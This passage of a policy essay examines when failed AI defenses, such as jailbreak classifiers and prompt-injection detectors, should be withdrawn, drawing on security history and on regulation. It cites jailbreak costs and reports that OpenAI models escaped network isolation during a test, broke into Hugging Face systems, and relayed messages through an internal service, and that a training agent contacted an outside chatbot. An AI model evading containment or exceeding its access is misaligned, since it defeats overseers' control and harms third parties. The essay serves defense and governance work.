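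Böhme argues that no security mechanism is effective "with finality", however well it does on a benchmark. He compares defenses to fishing nets, which are useful even though some fish will always get through, and which fishermen can improve by studying the fish that escape. He recommends looking for a way around a defense, repairing both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and repeating the process.

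This is good advice for improving a defense, but it doesn't say when to give one up. Christey's imaginary supplier patched his blocklist seven times before giving it up. Deciding when another repair is no longer worthwhile requires evidence about costs and benefits, in addition to counterexamples.

### A standard of evidence

The record suggests six requirements for a test that could justify keeping or dropping an AI defense:

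- The attacker knows how the defense works.
- The testers state the attacker's budget, including time, money, number of attempts and access to the system.
- They report what it cost to break the defense, instead of a pass or fail.
- They compare the system with and without the defense, to measure what it adds.
- They measure how many legitimate requests the defense blocks or spoils.
- The owner writes down beforehand which results would lead to withdrawal.

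The first requirement comes from Kerckhoffs, and the last addresses Herley's complaint that no observation can count against a security measure. The others make it possible to compare defenses that all eventually fail.

### What it costs to break a defense

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published figures on how long its experts took to break models' safeguards. In its December 2025 trends report, the institute said its experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have given all of these systems the same result. But the experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, in another model released six months later.

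Seven hours is still only a day's work. At an assumed $200 an hour, the cost rose from about $33 to $1,400, which might discourage a casual amateur but not a funded group. The time also depends on skill, and a less experienced attacker might need weeks or never succeed.

Other testers have used different units and goals:

| System tested | Attacker's goal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a filter or MELON, 2025 | A successful prompt injection | Typically 20 to 46 queries |
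| Chatbot with security rules at both ends of its prompt, 2026 | Nearly everything secret in the prompt | About 2,770 messages |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks | Under $300 each |
| Anthropic's public demonstration, 2025 | Answers to eight questions about chemical weapons | About 3,700 hours among 339 people, four of whom succeeded |

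These figures can't be ranked, because getting one email assistant to misbehave is much easier than getting eight detailed answers about weapons. A cost to break is meaningful only when the attacker's goal is stated too.

The first success also takes more effort than later ones, because others can copy a jailbreak with almost no effort until the company blocks it. Testers should therefore also report how long a successful attack keeps working and whether it works on other products. A jailbreak that takes 7 hours to find and works for a year is a bigger problem than one that takes an hour and stops working the next day.

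### What a 1% failure rate means

If a defense fails on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300). A program could make that many attempts in a few minutes, so a 1% failure rate offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

If the company closes the attacker's account after 20 attempts, the chance of at least one failure falls to 18%. Limiting attempts can help more than improving the filter, although it doesn't stop someone with many accounts or their own copy of the product.

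The same calculation shows how much testing a claim requires. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, since a defense that weak would pass such a test about one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts. The same reasoning applies to hours. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on Anthropic's 2026 classifier without finding a universal jailbreak. If each hour had the same chance of success, this is good evidence that attackers of similar skill would need more than about 570 hours on average to find one.

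Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who sends the same failed prompt 300 times may never succeed, while one who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. So the 95% illustrates the risk of repeated attempts but doesn't reliably predict a particular attacker's chance of success.

### What a second filter adds

Developers often respond to a filter that misses some attacks by adding another. This is a form of defense in depth, the practice of using several defenses so that the system still holds if one fails. If two filters each stop 90% of attacks and their failures are independent, the second stops 90% of what the first lets through, and 1% of attacks get past both. But if both filters fail on the same inputs, the second stops nothing that the first missed, and 10% still get through.

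The actual figure usually falls between the two, and a buyer can measure it by testing the second filter only on attacks that got past the first. If the first filter misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 40% of those, 4% of all attacks get past both. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably miss many of the same attacks. An adaptive attacker also looks for inputs that both filters miss, so testing on a fixed list of attacks is likely to give too low a figure. Combining a filter with a permission limit is more promising, because an email that gets past the filter still doesn't give the model access to a tool it lacks.

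A second filter can also block more legitimate requests. If each filter wrongly refuses 2% of requests, and they refuse different ones, together they wrongly refuse 4%. In the worst case, adding the second filter doubles the wrong refusals and stops no additional attacks.

### Measuring benefit and harm

Few tests of AI defenses measure what the defense adds in everyday use. A company could measure this by turning off a filter's blocking for a random sample of users, while still recording what it would have blocked, and comparing those users with everyone else. The company would learn how many blocked users give up and how many reword the request and succeed. This experiment would be reasonable for a filter that blocks insults or competitors' names, but reckless for one that blocks help with biological weapons, where testers would have to use staff or contractors instead of real users.

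If a system has several defenses, the company can use an easier check. It can sample the attacks that one filter stopped and count how many the model or another filter would have stopped anyway. Mozilla did something similar when it counted the connections that needed RC4 rather than all those that used it.

A defense's owner should set separate conditions for when to stop relying on it and when to switch it off. For example, the owner of a filter that protects an email assistant from prompt injection might write that he will stop counting the filter as a reason to let the assistant send email if a tester who knows the design can beat it for less than $1,000. He might also write that he will switch the filter off if it stops fewer than 10% of the attacks that other defenses miss, or spoils more than 2% of ordinary tasks. The right numbers depend on the harm an attack could do, but the owner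 should choose them before seeing the results, because afterwards he will always find a reason to keep the filter.

For the worst dangers, a failed defense may have no acceptable alternative. If a classifier against biological weapons fails its test, removing it would only make things worse, so the owner should keep it running but restrict the model, for instance by limiting who can use it or not releasing it. Failing the test means the defense no longer justifies accepting the risk, which has to be reduced in some other way. This kind of testing is also expensive, so it makes sense to demand it for a model that can help build weapons or move money, but much less sense for a shop's chatbot.

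### Trying the standard on past cases

The standard would have worked well for SHA-1. Suppose NIST had said in 2006 that SHA-1 certificates must be retired before the price of a collision fell below $1 million. The 2012 estimate put the price at $2.77 million that year and $700,000 by 2015, which implies it would fall below $1 million in about 2014. Browser makers could have set their deadlines accordingly, and the web would have finished moving to SHA-2 about three years earlier than it did.

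It would probably also have led to the browsers' filters being removed sooner. Google reviewed its filter for three months and found a way around it for every bug. That review could have taken place years earlier if keeping the filter had depended on the result.

Forced password changes are a harder test of the standard. The 2010 study measured their benefit fairly well. An attacker who knew an old password and had only a few guesses would have lost access to most of the accounts. But nobody measured how common such attackers are, or produced a comparable figure for the time users spent changing their passwords. Applying the standard would have identified this missing evidence, but wouldn't have settled whether to keep requiring the changes.

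Some AI defenses fail even without an adaptive attacker. The perplexity check stopped almost no harmful requests but refused more than two fifths of ordinary ones. PIGuard, a prompt injection filter, is harder to judge. It made attacks on GPT-5 Mini noticeably harder, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed. A company might accept that loss for an assistant that handles payments if it can't restrict the assistant's permissions instead.

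### Can secret evidence be enough?

All of this assumes somebody publishes the results. In December 2026, governments and companies asked the public to replace widely used cryptography because of evidence they kept secret.

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Rumors had circulated for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a common encryption method. Outside cryptographers could then read the papers and judge them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that by the next day it was clear the one new attack was no immediate danger, since it required a quantum computer and many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

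Other discoveries were kept secret. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged the owners of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name the algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call to move faster, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

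The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He declined to identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must move by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse said the deadlines were not optional.

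On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. Both companies would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

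There are good reasons to believe them. Two competing companies reported similar findings, and governments that had seen the evidence took it seriously. The British confirmation adds less than a fully independent one would, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner. Google's willingness to inconvenience its users is more convincing than a statement. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives no technical reason for Chrome's March 2027 deadline for dropping P-256 certificate authority keys beyond "increased urgency", but Google probably wouldn't show its users full-page warnings without a reason.

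Secret evidence was also enough because most of the work was already planned. The replacement algorithms existed, and organizations needed them anyway to protect against future quantum computers. If the warning turned out to be exaggerated, they would have switched a few years early, which is a tolerable mistake.

But moving fast also carries risks, and secrecy makes them harder to control. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears that a rushed upgrade could knock out important systems, and describes how people tried to work out what hadn't been disclosed. The head of Cloudflare advised assuming that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the family that includes P-256, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum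 computer. Schneier had heard from a source that P-256 was broken, at least in the cryptographers' sense, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. A hospital with a small budget can't tell from these accounts which of its systems to replace first.

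It is also hard to keep the algorithm secret while withdrawing it, because people have to know what to remove. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA told operators in its guidance to find and remove several encryption methods, some widely used to secure websites. Chrome named P-256 in its deadline. Neither proves which algorithm the discovery concerns, but each gives an attacker a good idea of where to look, so the companies can keep the method of attack secret for longer than its target.

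The company could prove that it has a practical attack without revealing how it works. An outsider could create a new key pair and publish only the public key, and the company would reply with the matching private key, which anyone could check. This would reveal which algorithm was weak. It also would not work if the discovery only shortens an attack that would still take too long to carry out. In that case, the company would have to let trusted experts examine the mathematics in private.

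Soghoian wants governments to brief academic cryptographers and let them speak publicly. He understands that experts who already know the details are sworn to secrecy. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had stopped the AI companies' cryptographic research and proposed security clearances and a first look at findings for any work that continues. Such rules may be justified, but they would leave fewer people able to check a claim, and those people would depend on the NSA for access.

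Secret evidence is much weaker as a reason to keep trusting a defense than as a reason to retire it. If officials wrongly call an algorithm weak, its users waste money replacing it, but if they wrongly call it strong, its users stay exposed without knowing it. This happened to TETRA's customers while the experts who had reviewed TEA1 kept quiet about its shortened key. An AI company that says its private tests found no serious jailbreak is asking for the same kind of trust, and it has a financial interest in being believed.

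For AI defenses, most of the useful evidence can be public. A working jailbreak for biological weapons should stay secret, but the company can still report who attacked the system, what they knew, what they were trying to get, how long they spent and how often they succeeded. The UK institute published its comparison of 10 minutes with 7 hours without revealing how to repeat the jailbreaks. An independent tester can keep the prompts secret, rerun them on the next version and tell the public whether the repair worked.

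## Who could withdraw an AI defense

Good evidence that a defense has failed isn't enough to make people stop relying on it. In the security cases, withdrawing a defense involved five jobs, usually shared among several bodies: testing the defense, having a respected body declare that it no longer counted as a defense, setting a deadline for dropping it, enforcing the deadline, and deciding what to do about those who couldn't meet it.

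| Job | Who did it in computer security | Who does it for AI defenses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Academic and independent researchers | The same, plus government institutes and developers | Outsiders need the developer's permission for deep access |
| Declare a failure | NIST, the IETF, 3GPP | OWASP, for a few uses | No official list of failed defenses |
| Set a date | NIST, Microsoft, Google | Developers, for their own products | No date that binds several companies |
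| Enforce it | Browser makers, federal buyers, payment-card auditors | Developers; the European Commission, for whole models | Little power over companies that build on a model |
| Handle exceptions | NIST through legacy use, Microsoft through settings for single accounts | Developers, privately | No public record |

### Who can test and who can warn

The UK AI Security Institute has shown that it can do the first job, since its experts broke the safeguards of every system they tested. But it is a research body, not a regulator, and it relies on companies to let it test models before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and also works with companies by voluntary agreement. Either could announce that a type of filter no longer stops skilled attackers, but could not order a company to stop relying on it. Testers who depend on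 a company's goodwill also have a reason to word such an announcement gently.

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is close to an official account of the weaknesses of AI defenses. It describes the main attacks on AI systems, possible mitigations, and the limits of some of those mitigations. NIST has also urged researchers to develop better mitigations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*. NIST labels some ciphers deprecated or disallowed, but the taxonomy doesn't do this for any AI defense, and nobody has to follow it.

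Vassilev and colleagues intend their terms to inform later standards and practice guides, so NIST could assign statuses to defenses in those documents. NIST would do better to judge specific uses, such as relying on an input classifier alone to protect an agent that can send money, because the term "input classifier" covers too many changing products for a single verdict.

OWASP has come closest to withdrawing an AI defense. It tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a security control, which rejects a specific defense for a specific purpose. OWASP can't force anyone to comply, but security staff often use its lists as a checklist. MITRE could do something similar in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and mitigations for them, which include guardrails and written guidelines for the model.

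### Laws that cover models rather than defenses

The European Union has the strongest powers of the bodies considered here. Companies sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI voluntarily, and signatories with the most capable models commit to safeguards that hold up under pressure such as jailbreaking. The code lists filters and refusal training only as examples, so a developer can replace one that fails. Under the AI Act, the law behind the code, the European Commission can evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce a serious risk and, as a last resort, order the model off the market. The Commission could therefore tell one company that its filter isn't good enough. To say that about a whole type of filter, it would have to revise the code or issue guidance.

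California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer, who chooses which defenses its safety framework contains. The law requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI (2026) published such a document in May to explain how its practices fit both SB 53 and the European code.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This may be the law's most useful rule for retiring a broken defense. Suppose a company's own testers defeat its filter against biological weapons with little effort, and the company keeps telling the public that the filter works. The state would only have to decide whether the company had misled people about the filter, without ruling on the filter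 itself.

In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

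A regulator with the power to refuse approval could refuse to accept a weak defense as grounds for approval. If it published its reasons, other developers would learn after a few refusals which defenses no longer count. But approval happens before release, and most of the defenses in the security cases failed years after they came into use, so the regulator would also need to reopen an approval when someone breaks the defense it relied on.

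### Two lists worth copying

In *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI list things that software makers should stop doing. This is the second version, which they revised after 78 public comments. They call each practice dangerous in products that critical infrastructure depends on, and recommend something better. For example, they recommend parameterized queries instead of inserting users' text directly into database commands. The list also includes using outdated cryptography, such as MD5, SHA-1 and the early versions of TLS.

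In the list, CISA and the FBI expect products to require a second login step for administrators by default, but they exempt products whose makers have announced that support will end before 2028. If a second step might delay a doctor in an emergency room, the maker can use other protections and should publish its reasoning. The agencies also warn that leaving a practice off the list doesn't mean they approve of it.

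The guidance is voluntary, so its declarations aren't enforced, but buyers can still use such a list. CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* advises purchasing managers to judge vendors against a similar list of common flaws.

The second model is a registry. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority keeps public tables of the options that internet protocols can use, including the ciphers for TLS. A column in these tables used to mark options Y or N. Y meant the IETF recommended an option for its intended purpose. N usually meant the IETF had not evaluated it, so an option could have an N because it was weak or because nobody had examined it.

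*IANA Registry Updates for TLS and DTLS* (Salowey and Turner, 2025) added a third mark, D for "discouraged", and gave it to 26 combinations of ciphers and related methods. Eight of these use RC4, which the IETF had banned from TLS almost eleven years earlier. Adding or removing a D takes a formal IETF decision, and the entry has to include enough information to show the reason. Users check the references to learn whether they should avoid the option or must never use it.

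AI defenses have the same problem that the old N created. When no one has published an attack on a defense, a buyer can't tell whether experts tried hard and failed or nobody tried. A register could separate these cases by combining the registry's marks with CISA's practice of naming a replacement. On the evidence published so far, some entries might look like this:

| Defense and purpose | Mark | Reason | Replacement |
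|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt instructions, to keep a password secret | Discouraged | Persistent attackers extract it | Keep the password in separate software |
| System-prompt instructions, to keep a shop's assistant on topic | Recommended | They cost little, and a failure does little harm | None needed |
| A prompt injection detector, as the reason for letting an agent send money | Discouraged | Adaptive attackers beat every detector in the twelve-defense study | Permission limits |
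| A new detector that no outside expert has attacked | Not evaluated | No evidence either way | Unknown |

A company could still run the detector under the third entry, but it could not cite the detector as the reason for giving the agent access to a bank account.

### When a rule keeps a weak measure in place

Official lists can also keep a bad defense in use, as audits may have done with RC4 and password expiry. If a law required every chatbot to have a keyword filter, companies would probably keep the filter to pass inspection long after it had stopped being useful, and they might spend less on anything the inspector didn't check.

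Rules can avoid this by requiring a result, such as a minimum cost to break the system. But a small company may not know whether it meets such a rule, and an auditor can check for a filter much more easily than for a result. As a compromise, a rule can refer to a list that someone else maintains, as the payment card industry did when it withdrew early TLS.

### The card industry's postponed deadline

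The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council writes the security standard that shops and payment companies must follow under their contracts with banks and card networks. In April 2014, NIST found that TLS 1.0 and its predecessor, SSL, were unsafe and that no patch could adequately repair them. A year later, the council announced that neither would count as a security control after 30 June 2016. In December 2015, it postponed the deadline to 30 June 2018 (Gray, 2015, *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS*).

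Professional Security's *PCI DSS deadline back to 2018* quotes the council's general manager, Stephen Orfei, as saying that the change was technically simple but that "a lot of business issues surfaced" in talks with merchants, payment processors and banks. Jeremy King, the council's international director, told eWeek that the council felt able to wait partly because it wasn't seeing criminals reach card data through these flaws.

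King's reason is weaker than it sounds, because a criminal who decrypts intercepted traffic may leave no trace at the shop. The council itself had warned that anyone using the old protocols risked a breach. Its list of those who gave feedback includes restaurant, hotel and retail associations, which had to pay for the change, but no group that represented cardholders. However, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Bulletin on Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015) cites a survey in which 67% of websites had inadequate security that November. Enforcing the original date might have left many shops unable to take cards or openly breaking the rules.

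The council attached conditions to the two-year extension. Payment processors had to offer their customers a newer version of TLS by June 2016, and new systems couldn't use the old protocols at all. A company that still depended on the old protocols had to write a plan listing which systems used them, what data was at risk, how it was reducing that risk, and when it would finish replacing them. Assessors could check its progress.

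Payment terminals could keep using SSL and early TLS after the 2018 deadline if someone verified that no known attack worked on them. Gray notes that this check had to be repeated whenever a new flaw came to light, so the exception could end without a new rule. The PCI Security Standards Council let other companies keep the old protocols too, but its *Migrating from SSL and Early TLS Resource Guide* says they should not be "used as a security control" after the deadline. An AI regulator could likewise let companies keep a weak filter as long as they did not count it as protection.

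The IETF has since deprecated the new minimum, TLS 1.1, too, and CISA and the FBI include it in their list of bad practices. But the council's final deadline required a secure version "as defined by NIST", so the standard could become stricter when NIST changed its advice. A company that had installed only the minimum would have had to upgrade twice.

### What OpenAI withdrew by itself

AI developers can do all five jobs for products they run on their own servers. In January 2023 OpenAI released a free classifier for detecting AI-written text, and in July it withdrew the tool for low accuracy. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the classifier caught 26% of AI-written text in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing.

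Suppose a teacher checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. At those rates, the tool would correctly flag 26 essays and wrongly flag 81, so about three in four flags would be wrong. OpenAI published both rates on the day it released the tool and warned against using it as the main basis for a decision. It said it wanted to learn whether such an imperfect tool was useful. OpenAI withdrew the tool after six months, which is quick for a failed defense. Withdrawal was easy because no other system depended on the tool and OpenAI could switch it off for everyone at once.

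OpenAI's changes in 2026 were much more disruptive. In July it paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after seeing kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company used these failures to write new tests.

In a more serious failure the same month, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models used an internal service for storing software packages to pass messages between agents and to reach the internet. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the day after the service crashed, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

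In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI tightened the isolation and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. Staff were to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false.

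The new arrangements were tested on 20 September, when an agent in training used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. If the alert was in the most serious category, that was far longer than the 30-minute rule allows. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order.

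OpenAI still isolates its models, but it no longer assumes that isolation alone will contain a capable one. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, it now argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI. A safety case could help retire defenses because it has to state which defenses it depends on. If someone breaks one of them, the argument fails until the company repairs it.

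OpenAI still judges its own safeguards, though. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. METR and Redwood Research have had some role as outsiders, publishing their own investigation of the July breakout.

Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid pauses, because their competitors may carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might call for a pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that many developers' policies include conditions for halting development. These apply when a dangerous ability appears before the company has a suitable defense. Companies could extend them to cover defenses that later fail.

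### Who would pay and who would object

All the main proposals for changing this need independent testing, because someone must establish that a defense has failed. If developers choose and pay their own testers, the testers have a reason to please them. Charging developers a fee and having a public body distribute it to testers would reduce that problem. Developers would probably object less to the fee than to giving outsiders deep access to unreleased models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* does support stronger public institutions for evaluating models before release, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reporting. Large companies can afford such requirements more easily than small ones, so a regulator should base the amount of testing on the risk. Testing also misses faults that appear later, such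 as the setting that left Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers off on its contractor platforms for about a year.

A public register of failed defenses would be fairly cheap. Carlini typically needs only a few hours to break a published defense, although the register's staff would also have to check each attack and hear the designer's reply. Taxpayers or a group of companies could pay for a small team at NIST or a similar body. Companies that sell guardrails would resist, perhaps through legal action, since being listed could end a product. The register would also miss private defenses. Its entries would go out of date, so each would need a version number and an expiry date.

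Procurement rules would give the register some force. A government could refuse to count a discouraged defense when deciding whether an AI agent is safe to buy. Suppliers would pay for better designs at first and pass some of the cost on to taxpayers. Some agencies would object because they want the new tools quickly. The rules would not cover companies that never sell to governments, but banks, hospitals and other large buyers could put the same condition in their contracts, as the card networks did.

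Liability would reach more companies. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers would certainly resist, and they would pass the cost on to customers. But lawsuits are slow, and a victim may be unable to show which defense failed. Nor can a company pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

Liability might even make useless defenses harder to remove, as Dekker's argument about cautious executives suggests. A register of discouraged defenses would help, because a victim could cite it against a company that had relied on one, and a company that had removed one could cite it to justify the removal.

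Insurers could act sooner than courts, by charging more or refusing cover when a company relies on a defense that is known to fail. But insurers set prices using past losses, and they have little such data for AI agents. If thousands of companies use the same model, one new attack could also produce thousands of claims in a week, a risk that many insurers would rather exclude. Insurers' checklists, like auditors', can also go out of date.

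None of these bodies would have quite the power that browser makers had over websites, because browsers sat between every site and its visitors. The cloud companies and agent platforms through which many businesses use AI models come closest. A platform could warn customers who connect an agent that reads strangers' email to a tool that sends money without approval, and later refuse to allow the connection. However, several of the large cloud companies also sell the filters, which gives them a conflict of interest.

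### Models that nobody can recall

All of this works best for models that stay on a company's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. If researchers later break the model's refusal training, the developer can publish a better version but can't retrieve the old one. GSMA and 3GPP faced a similar difficulty with phones that already contained A5/2, but people eventually replace their phones, while a copied model file can last indefinitely.

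The European Commission could order an open model off the market, and reputable websites would stop offering it, but existing copies would still work. A ban could also apply to the services that run open models for paying customers. OpenAI wants governments to impose security duties on these services as well as on developers. Rules for these services would cover many ordinary users, but not a criminal group that runs the model on its own computers.

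For open-weight models, the decision therefore has to come before release. Testers would need to assume that attackers can remove any separate filter and retrain the model to undo its refusals, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This standard is stricter than the one for closed models because developers can't correct a mistake after releasing the weights, though developers of open models would object to the difference. If they released fewer models, much of the harm would fall on the companies and researchers who depend on them. A rule in one country also wouldn't stop a developer in another from releasing a similar model.
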